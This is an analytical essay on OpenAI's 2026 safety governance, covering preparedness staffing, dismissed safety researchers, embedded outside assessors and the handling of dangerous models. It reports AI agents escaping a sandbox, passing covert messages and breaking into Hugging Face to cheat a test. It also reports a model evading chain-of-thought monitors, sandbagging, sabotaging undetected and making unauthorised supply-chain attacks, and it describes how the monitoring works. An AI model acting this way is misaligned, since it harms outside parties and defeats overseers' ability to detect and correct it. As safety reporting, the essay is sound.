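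He also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. This makes Scandinaro's new subject an especially hard case for integration. A cybersecurity specialist who wants a delay asks researchers to wait before releasing something they have made. If Scandinaro concludes that AI agents should do less of OpenAI's research, he will be asking his colleagues to give up tools they use every day and slow the project on which their leaders have staked the company's future.

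## The case that an internal post cannot bind the company

However OpenAI arranges its teams, it pays its head of preparedness, decides whom the head reports to, and can reassign the head at any time. The executives who make those decisions also oversee the launches the head might want to delay. Critics conclude that no internal post can bind the company, because the company can always remove a check that becomes inconvenient, so they want checks from outside.

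The argument holds even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a head of preparedness believes that a new model's safeguards would not stop the hospital gang, and asks for a month's delay. Altman respects the head but thinks the risk is small, and a rival is about to launch, so he says no. After two more launches like this, he sincerely believes that someone else would have better judgement. The new head knows why the old one left. After a few more replacements, the job is held by someone who seldom asks for a delay.

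Nothing public suggests that this happened to any of OpenAI's three heads of preparedness. But the company moved Mądry after about nine months and Scandinaro after less than six, and it did not have to justify either move to anyone outside the company.

Critics can also cite the experience of OpenAI's board, which had far more power than a Head of Preparedness. The board fired Altman in November 2023. The company soon rehired him, and three directors who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). People still disagree about why the board acted, so this was not a clean test of a safety veto. It does suggest that the power to dismiss a chief executive gives directors little control if they lose their seats when they use it.

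### Departures and a closure

Jan Leike, the former co-leader of Superalignment, is probably the best-known critic. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, October 2024) and that the company was long overdue in getting serious about the implications of AGI (Fortune, May 2024). He had some experience of the company's priorities, since his team had reportedly never received most of the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

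When Leike repeated the criticism to the Financial Times in August 2026, he had long been at Anthropic, a competitor, and could no longer see OpenAI's work from the inside. Brockman defended the new structure for organising safety work, but that does not answer Leike's complaint that OpenAI cares too little about safety.

Outsiders can hardly settle that from what people write when they leave. Leike's co-leader, Sutskever, who presumably knew much the same things, resigned in the same week and wrote that he trusted OpenAI to make AGI "both safe and beneficial". Sutskever may just have been polite, since he later founded his own company to work on safe AI.

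About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the few months up to August 2024, according to Fortune. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine he suspected that the others who left shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, though he could not speak for all of them. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

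These departures are better evidence about trust than about risk. When half of a company's safety staff leave within months, many of them have probably stopped believing that their concerns change much. Measuring how dangerous a model is requires test results. A company that had never hired safety researchers would have none to lose, but its models would be no safer. People also leave for better pay, more freedom or more interesting work at a rival, and some who are worried stay because they think they can do more good inside.

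Even then, it is often unclear exactly what they saw. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they offered few details. Agreements as strict as the signatories claimed would explain this, but readers are left little to check.

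The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is easier to verify. Eight days after Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed the team in the preceding weeks and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Altman had announced the team in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader, to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI gave Achiam the new title of chief futurist, and by July he was leaving the company.

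The closure has very little bearing on dangerous capabilities, because the team did not test models or design safeguards. OpenAI also did not dismiss the team's staff, which is the best point in the company's favour. The critics' argument depends only on the timing. Altman announced the team publicly when he created it, and OpenAI closed it within a year and a half without an announcement. He had announced Scandinaro's appointment in much the same way, and he was just as free to reverse it.

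### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

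OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. A week later they replied in a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking a story to The Information about OpenAI's newest models being harder to monitor, or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

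Each described a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the mailbox for recruiting and never acted on her request to revoke that access. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working across companies on keeping AI models monitorable. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

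OpenAI responded on X the next day. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes its statement that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also praised the researchers' work and their willingness to challenge ideas. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not say which policies the three had broken. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports only a general explanation, that OpenAI's work requires "a high degree of trust".

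Nobody outside the company can tell who is right. Three different reasons for three dismissals could reflect three separate breaches or a company looking for pretexts. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in secrecy, because details of how it monitors a model that is good at hacking could help someone defeat the monitoring. Employers also often have legal reasons for not publishing their allegations against former staff. But all three researchers had posted in September in favour of slowing AI development or about safety concerns, and it is natural for their former colleagues to notice that.

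The case does show that safety staff have little protection. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. The specialists who inherited the Preparedness team's work report to the head of safety too. OpenAI had advertised the Head of Preparedness post as at-will, so it could presumably have dismissed Scandinaro the same way.

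In 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of Superalignment, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. A company may well be right to dismiss people who leak, but the company decides what counts as a leak, and staff who are unsure what is allowed will tend to tell outsiders less than they could.

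### Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants

That same week, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI grows more capable. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary as it hurried from launch to launch.

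Readers can judge Robinson's argument without having to trust him, which makes it more useful than his resignation. The resignation is no stronger evidence of danger than anyone else's. Trial and error is a good way to build a product when errors do little harm. If a chatbot gives silly answers, its developer can fix it the following week. But patients would be harmed before a developer could learn from a model that helped criminals shut down hundreds of hospitals.

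He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which rely on layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

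OpenAI's reply describes more layers, which is part of what Robinson asked for, but does not address his complaint about speed. It also leaves OpenAI to judge what it can safely manage. On this point, the nuclear comparison supports the critics even more than it does in Robinson's own argument. An American nuclear operator needs a licence from a federal regulator, which can order a plant to shut down, whereas OpenAI needed no licence to release the models in its system cards.

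The comparison has limits. After decades of experience, engineers know most of the ways reactors fail, while AI researchers are still discovering what their models can do. A reactor also doesn't search for gaps in its containment, whereas OpenAI's models did in July. Layers of backup help most when they fail independently, but a capable model might get through several with the same method. Careful planning is still worth copying, but other people may know less about how to do it for AI than Robinson hoped.

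### The embedded assessors

OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that these "supplement" its own tests under the Preparedness Framework. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that most such testing came too late, because outsiders often saw a model only shortly before its release. By then the model might already have done harm, as in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's models carried out while the company was still testing them. Testers who saw only the model also could not check the company's monitoring or how its staff responded to alarms.

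Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and on 12 September Altman made a similar promise. Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for these evaluations. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, one task is to check whether the evidence in a safety case holds up and whether OpenAI's staff kept to its conditions. Developers would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could ask for redactions.

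On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study how models behave and work internally. Most of the terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, or were collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

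| Assessor | What it examines | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned |
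| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment; one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Transluce will get much deeper access than outsiders usually do. It will see models' raw written reasoning, many records from past training and tests, and at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use. But OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request to see more. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives the company a reason not to refuse too much.

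The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay is reasonable if a report reveals a weakness in a monitor that attackers could exploit before OpenAI fixes it. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can remove the evidence behind one. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way.

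None of the four has announced any power to stop a launch. They put pressure on OpenAI mainly by publishing, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can therefore publish findings about a model only after OpenAI has released it, which is too late to persuade anyone to hold it back.

On paper, Transluce has a clearer route to the board than Scandinaro had as Head of Preparedness, even though it is an outsider on a six-week visit. It will give its full, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it can take its concerns there directly if talks with OpenAI's executives fail. The board can overrule Altman and reverse a launch decision.

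Many safety researchers were still disappointed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. Von Arx said talking to employees matters because they "help you find your blind spots". Korbak, who is no longer at the company, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back".

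OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. This is a fair description of a pilot, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. But it is not what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Anthropic came closer when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have employee-like access and that it could not veto their reports, although it could require narrow redactions.

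The restrictions may already be affecting the work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. That would be a serious loss, because Apollo is investigating whether OpenAI would notice a model working against the company.

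The three dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. They were wrong about METR, which OpenAI signed with less than six weeks after their letter. Their fear about auditors' access was more accurate.

### The White House commitments

The other new check applies to the whole industry. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls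 are due a month later.

That order is awkward because each company will choose its auditor before anyone has settled the minimum its controls must meet. A company with weak controls might prefer a less demanding auditor. It is also unclear how much the deadline will change at OpenAI. The company already has safety teams and, according to Mowshowitz, presents its embedded assessments as part of keeping its promises under the accord, a claim he thought "plausibly true". If four pilots with limited access satisfy the accord, it requires less than Altman offered in September.

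The commitments are voluntary, so a safety team or an auditor can stop a launch only if the company has agreed to obey them. The government may have more influence. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government asked it to, and a company that hopes for friendly regulation has good reason to grant such requests. But an administration can lose interest, and officials can ask for a delay only if someone tells them that a model is dangerous. California's SB 53 carries legal penalties but lets companies write most of their own rules.

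### What outsiders need from the inside

People who defend an internal post reply that outsiders would struggle to do the job. An assessor who arrives for six weeks has to learn how OpenAI trains its models before being able to tell an odd result from a normal one. An employee already knows this, and may hear about a problem over lunch months before it reaches a report. Von Arx's complaint about Slack supports this reply, since she wants assessors to have the kind of access that a Head of Preparedness would have had by default.

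Voluntary outside checks are also easy to withdraw. OpenAI can let a pilot expire without dismissing anyone, and doing so would attract less attention than moving Scandinaro did. An assessor who hopes for a second, deeper contract has a reason to please the company, much as an employee does. Transluce's refusal of payment reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, because access is very valuable to a research group.

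The critics are right that an internal post cannot bind OpenAI, but most of the outside checks it has accepted cannot bind it either. A binding check would need powers that OpenAI could not take back, such as a regulator's power to refuse a licence or a court's power to enforce a safety rule. Until one exists, outside assessors are useful mainly because they make it harder for the company to ignore a problem quietly. A head of preparedness who is overruled after advising against a launch normally has to keep quiet about it, whereas Apollo, one of the assessors, can publish its conclusions.

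Even a regulator would need someone competent inside the company. Suppose Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's tests misses a common kind of deception. Somebody at OpenAI has to understand the finding, work out which past results it undermines, build a better test, and persuade the researchers to run it before the next launch. If nobody has the time or standing to do this, even an accurate report will change nothing. The work spans several subjects, so it would have suited a Head of Preparedness.

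The Hugging Face investigation relied on such a person. METR was independent enough to criticise OpenAI in public, and it published a detailed report in late August, but it needed Korbak to explain the company's systems. OpenAI dismissed him about a month later, and he says the reason was how he had talked to METR.

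## What OpenAI did when its models became dangerous

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI had to deal with a model that attacked another company, and then with a new model that it rated Critical for hacking. How it handled them is the best available test of the three views about a post like Scandinaro's. Those views differ on two questions.

The first question is whether safety findings changed what OpenAI built and released. If Brockman's case for integration is right, they should have. Critics of internal checks would expect OpenAI to act on the findings only when it also had another reason to. The second question is whether anyone saw the risks as a whole, which is the main job of a single head.

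### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well several models could attack software. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and left out many of the safeguards that protect its public products to see the models' full ability. Some of the models got out of the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, looking for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

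OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several reasons why the models went so far. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution. The agents (copies of the models working by themselves) rarely gave up, and they had found an unintended way to leave each other messages. About 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones. Earlier training had also rewarded some complicated kinds of cheating, which may have taught the research model to try them again.

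OpenAI had several chances to notice the danger. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to the hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, responders took it offline. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its part in the attack two days later.

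Nobody saw the whole risk in time. OpenAI wrote that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July alert, although another team had seen signs of both in May. This supports the argument that someone senior should collect such observations. But OpenAI still had a Head of Preparedness then, and it is unclear whether any of this reached him.

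Catching it may not have been Scandinaro's responsibility. The framework's testing rules cover planned releases and major internal agents, so a research prototype could fall outside them. But OpenAI used these hacking tests to decide what safeguards its models needed, which was the kind of work the Preparedness team did. OpenAI's account does not identify the team that ran the tests, and mentions neither Scandinaro nor Preparedness.

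The company had a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be a little optimistic, since OpenAI had improved the monitoring after learning of the attack. Pachocki's explanation was that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This was a mistake in the threat model, because OpenAI had thought hard about criminals using its models but apparently much less about a model attacking someone to pass a test.

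Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The earlier warnings all came before 7 July, and they matter more than the attack for judging how OpenAI manages risk.

### The training pause

OpenAI immediately stopped using its frontier models for research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job which could safely restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

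In this case, a safety problem clearly changed what OpenAI built, or at least when it built it. But the problem was an accident on another company's computers, not a result that evaluators had reported through the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI resisted that reading, telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also citing its findings about Astra. The order of events makes this explanation hard to accept for the pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the pause after the Hugging Face attack and gives its purpose as strengthening the company's training systems. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI introduced strict controls after the attack and concluded only "soon after" that Astra might be Critical.

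Embarrassment could explain some of this. In late July Fortune described "significant pressure" on OpenAI from security researchers, executives and much of the AI industry to explain itself. But if OpenAI had paused mainly to impress the public, it would have said so from the start, and it seems to have announced the two-week pause only on 18 August, when it was over. The pause also delayed research that the company badly wanted to do. It seems more likely that the attack frightened people inside OpenAI. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), a source described a wider shift in thinking at the AI labs after the attack.

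The pause only partly fits the critics' view. OpenAI made its biggest change after an outsider was harmed, as they would have predicted. But it stopped a valuable training run without any known order from a court or regulator, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that a company cannot restrain itself.

### The new monitoring and its cost

When OpenAI described the pause on 18 August, it also described a much broader monitoring system. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or piece of a word. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which examine what the model has done and, where possible, its reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes.

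OpenAI required this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. From 7 August, the requirement covered every use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI said the monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to get output from it. If the agents in a monitored test use 100 hours of computing time, watching them takes about another 20. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine". This overstates it because the figure applies only to monitored work, and OpenAI said it varied widely.

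It is still a large expense. It is also a firmer commitment than the 20% promised to Superalignment, because researchers have to pay for the monitoring as part of any monitored job they start.

The monitoring is good evidence for integration, because a separate team would have needed a lot of help from research staff to put detectors inside a training run. But OpenAI built the system after the attack, when the need was obvious, even though its specialists had been free to propose it in May.

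### From a warning to a Critical rating

OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It based this conclusion on a few days of internal test results and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

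This is the clearest case of a test result changing what OpenAI did. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could have kept quiet about it. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) quotes Altman's post on X that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. OpenAI slowed down anyway, which is evidence against the idea that competition always determines what AI companies do.

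It is harder to settle whether OpenAI kept its own rules. The framework called for a halt until OpenAI had worked out safeguards for a Critical model, but in August OpenAI continued the work on Astra that met the new controls. OpenAI could reply that Astra was not yet officially Critical, and that the new controls were the missing safeguards. That defence is reasonable, but the episode is still the best evidence for critics of internal checks, because OpenAI was writing the standard and judging its own compliance within the same few weeks, and nobody outside the company could have told it that the standard was too low.

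On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke through the protections of a well-defended web browser and a well-defended operating system.

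Outside tests generally showed that Astra was much more capable, but were less clear about how close it was to the Critical threshold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had a 39% success rate on "Hard" challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. These results don't necessarily place Astra below Critical, because an attacker who can try many targets does not need to succeed every time.

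The strongest outside evidence came three months later. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took over the British institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the later model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

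The institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The results support OpenAI's judgement that the model was dangerous, but they don't show whether its safeguards were good enough. The British government's cybersecurity agency still responded to the results by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

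### The safeguards and the release

Astra was a Critical model, so it needed safeguards during development too. OpenAI planned for the danger that criminals like the hospital gang might use it, and the danger that it might do something harmful that nobody had asked for, as the research model had in July.

OpenAI relied first on refusals to stop criminals. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI backed up the refusals with automated filters and stricter model behaviour for accounts it considered risky. It also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

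These limits also affected defenders, most of whom would have to wait for access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that even tasks unrelated to cybersecurity could be interrupted.

To guard against Astra itself, OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model and tightened access to them. Astra had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's own staff could use it, and their use was restricted at first. The monitoring could alert people with the power to stop Astra's work. OpenAI also built a test based on the July attack. The test gave a model the hardest hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

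Some evidence conflicts with OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI was relying heavily on this kind of monitoring, though it worked less well on the company's most dangerous model.

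Less than a month after the release, the AI Security Institute found that in simulations Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's systems depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two organisations ran different tests, so this does not refute OpenAI's results, but a model that behaves well in its developer's tests may behave worse in others. OpenAI had already added a similar warning to the system card on 9 September, though it would have been more useful before the launch. It wrote that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that the results should be read alongside evidence that the model can sometimes recognise a test.

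OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning and two days after the Critical rating. It had judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the same undefined standard it had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex. It had restarted its largest training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

The safety findings therefore affected the timing of Astra's release, how well OpenAI protected the model and who could use its most dangerous abilities, but they didn't stop the release. Someone who trusts OpenAI will see safety staff fixing a problem quickly so that a useful product could go ahead. A critic will point out that most launch schedules can absorb a four-week delay, and that OpenAI hasn't yet shown what it would do about a problem that took a year to fix.

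The coming share sale is another possible explanation for OpenAI's caution. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were acceptably safe. A company about to sell shares has reason both to look careful and to launch its best product soon, so the sale could explain either the delay or how short it was. That means it doesn't help much in choosing between the three views, though I expect executives were thinking about it.

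### The framework rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, a change the July attack had shown was overdue. The new version would bring together the safeguards for training and for release, and better reflect what future models can do and where they run.

OpenAI had expected to finish an update before any model reached Critical, but it rated and released Astra under the old version. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", meaning structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. That seems to be its last public statement on this, and it is unclear whether a finished version has appeared since. OpenAI has not said whether the update will change the thresholds, give the Safety Advisory Group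 any power to stop work, or quantify "sufficiently minimize".

Until OpenAI publishes the new framework, many of its strictest rules exist only in blog posts and system cards. The rules may be good, and OpenAI's staff may follow them closely, but outsiders have to piece them together from several documents and may not notice if the company quietly drops one.

It is also unclear who is writing the new version. Refining the framework had been part of Scandinaro's job, which he left only weeks before the company announced what could be the most important revision so far. The July attack exposed a gap between research, security and safety that a specialist in just one of them could easily leave open.

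### Fears about unreleased models

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its new practices on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides its safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. During internal use, it tests their alignment and watches them closely. After release, it protects against both misuse and misalignment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

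In July, by comparison, agents had been on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI detected them. But the 35 seconds begin only once somebody gives the order, so the speed is of little use if the monitors miss the problem. OpenAI had just found that Astra could sometimes evade them.

Six days later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many people at the two companies no longer believed they could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources told Mills about models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose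 profits over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. This only partly addresses the fear, because slower releases don't reduce the danger a model poses inside the company. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The sources were anonymous, and Mills did not separate the complaints about OpenAI from those about Anthropic, so the report is a poor guide to how many people at OpenAI were worried. But OpenAI's leaders were saying some similar things under their own names. Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring "to a sufficient degree" (quoted in Abdullahi (2026), *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). He said OpenAI was prepared to hold back further scaling when necessary, but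 announced no immediate slowdown. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

Integration seems to have worked in one respect, because the people who run OpenAI's research were well aware of the danger. But the critics' objection still stands, since those people also decided how much danger to accept.

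### Who made the decisions

OpenAI has published a good deal about what it did in these months and very little about who decided it:

| Decision | Whom OpenAI has put on record |
|---|---|
| Letting the hacking test continue, 27 June | Unnamed on-call staff, who advised that it need not stop |
| Pausing training after the attack | Pachocki, who briefed reporters |
| Warning that Astra might be Critical, 7 August | Nobody; the statement is signed "OpenAI" |
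| Rewriting the framework, announced 18 August | Nobody; the statement is signed "OpenAI" |
| Rating Astra Critical, 1 September | Glaese and a researcher, Fouad Matin, who briefed reporters |
| Releasing Astra, 3 September | Nobody; the safety overview names no decision-maker |

The final decision to release Astra belonged to Altman or his designee. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's main explanation of its first Critical rating, does not mention the Safety Advisory Group, even though OpenAI had reported the group's verdict on GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The group may have done its job as usual, but readers could not tell from *Path to Astra* whether anyone had advised against the release.

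None of these announcements mentions Scandinaro or credits the Preparedness team. The people who spoke to reporters came from research, which fits the July reorganisation. A Head of Preparedness would have been the obvious person to explain the rating, but OpenAI no longer had one. Scandinaro was still at the company and may have contributed.

The timing of the reorganisation does not show that it caused any of the events around it. The agents had been leaving each other messages since May, long before Scandinaro changed jobs, so his move cannot explain why OpenAI missed the early warnings. OpenAI treated Astra more carefully in August, but this was so soon after the attack that it does not prove the new structure worked better than the old one.
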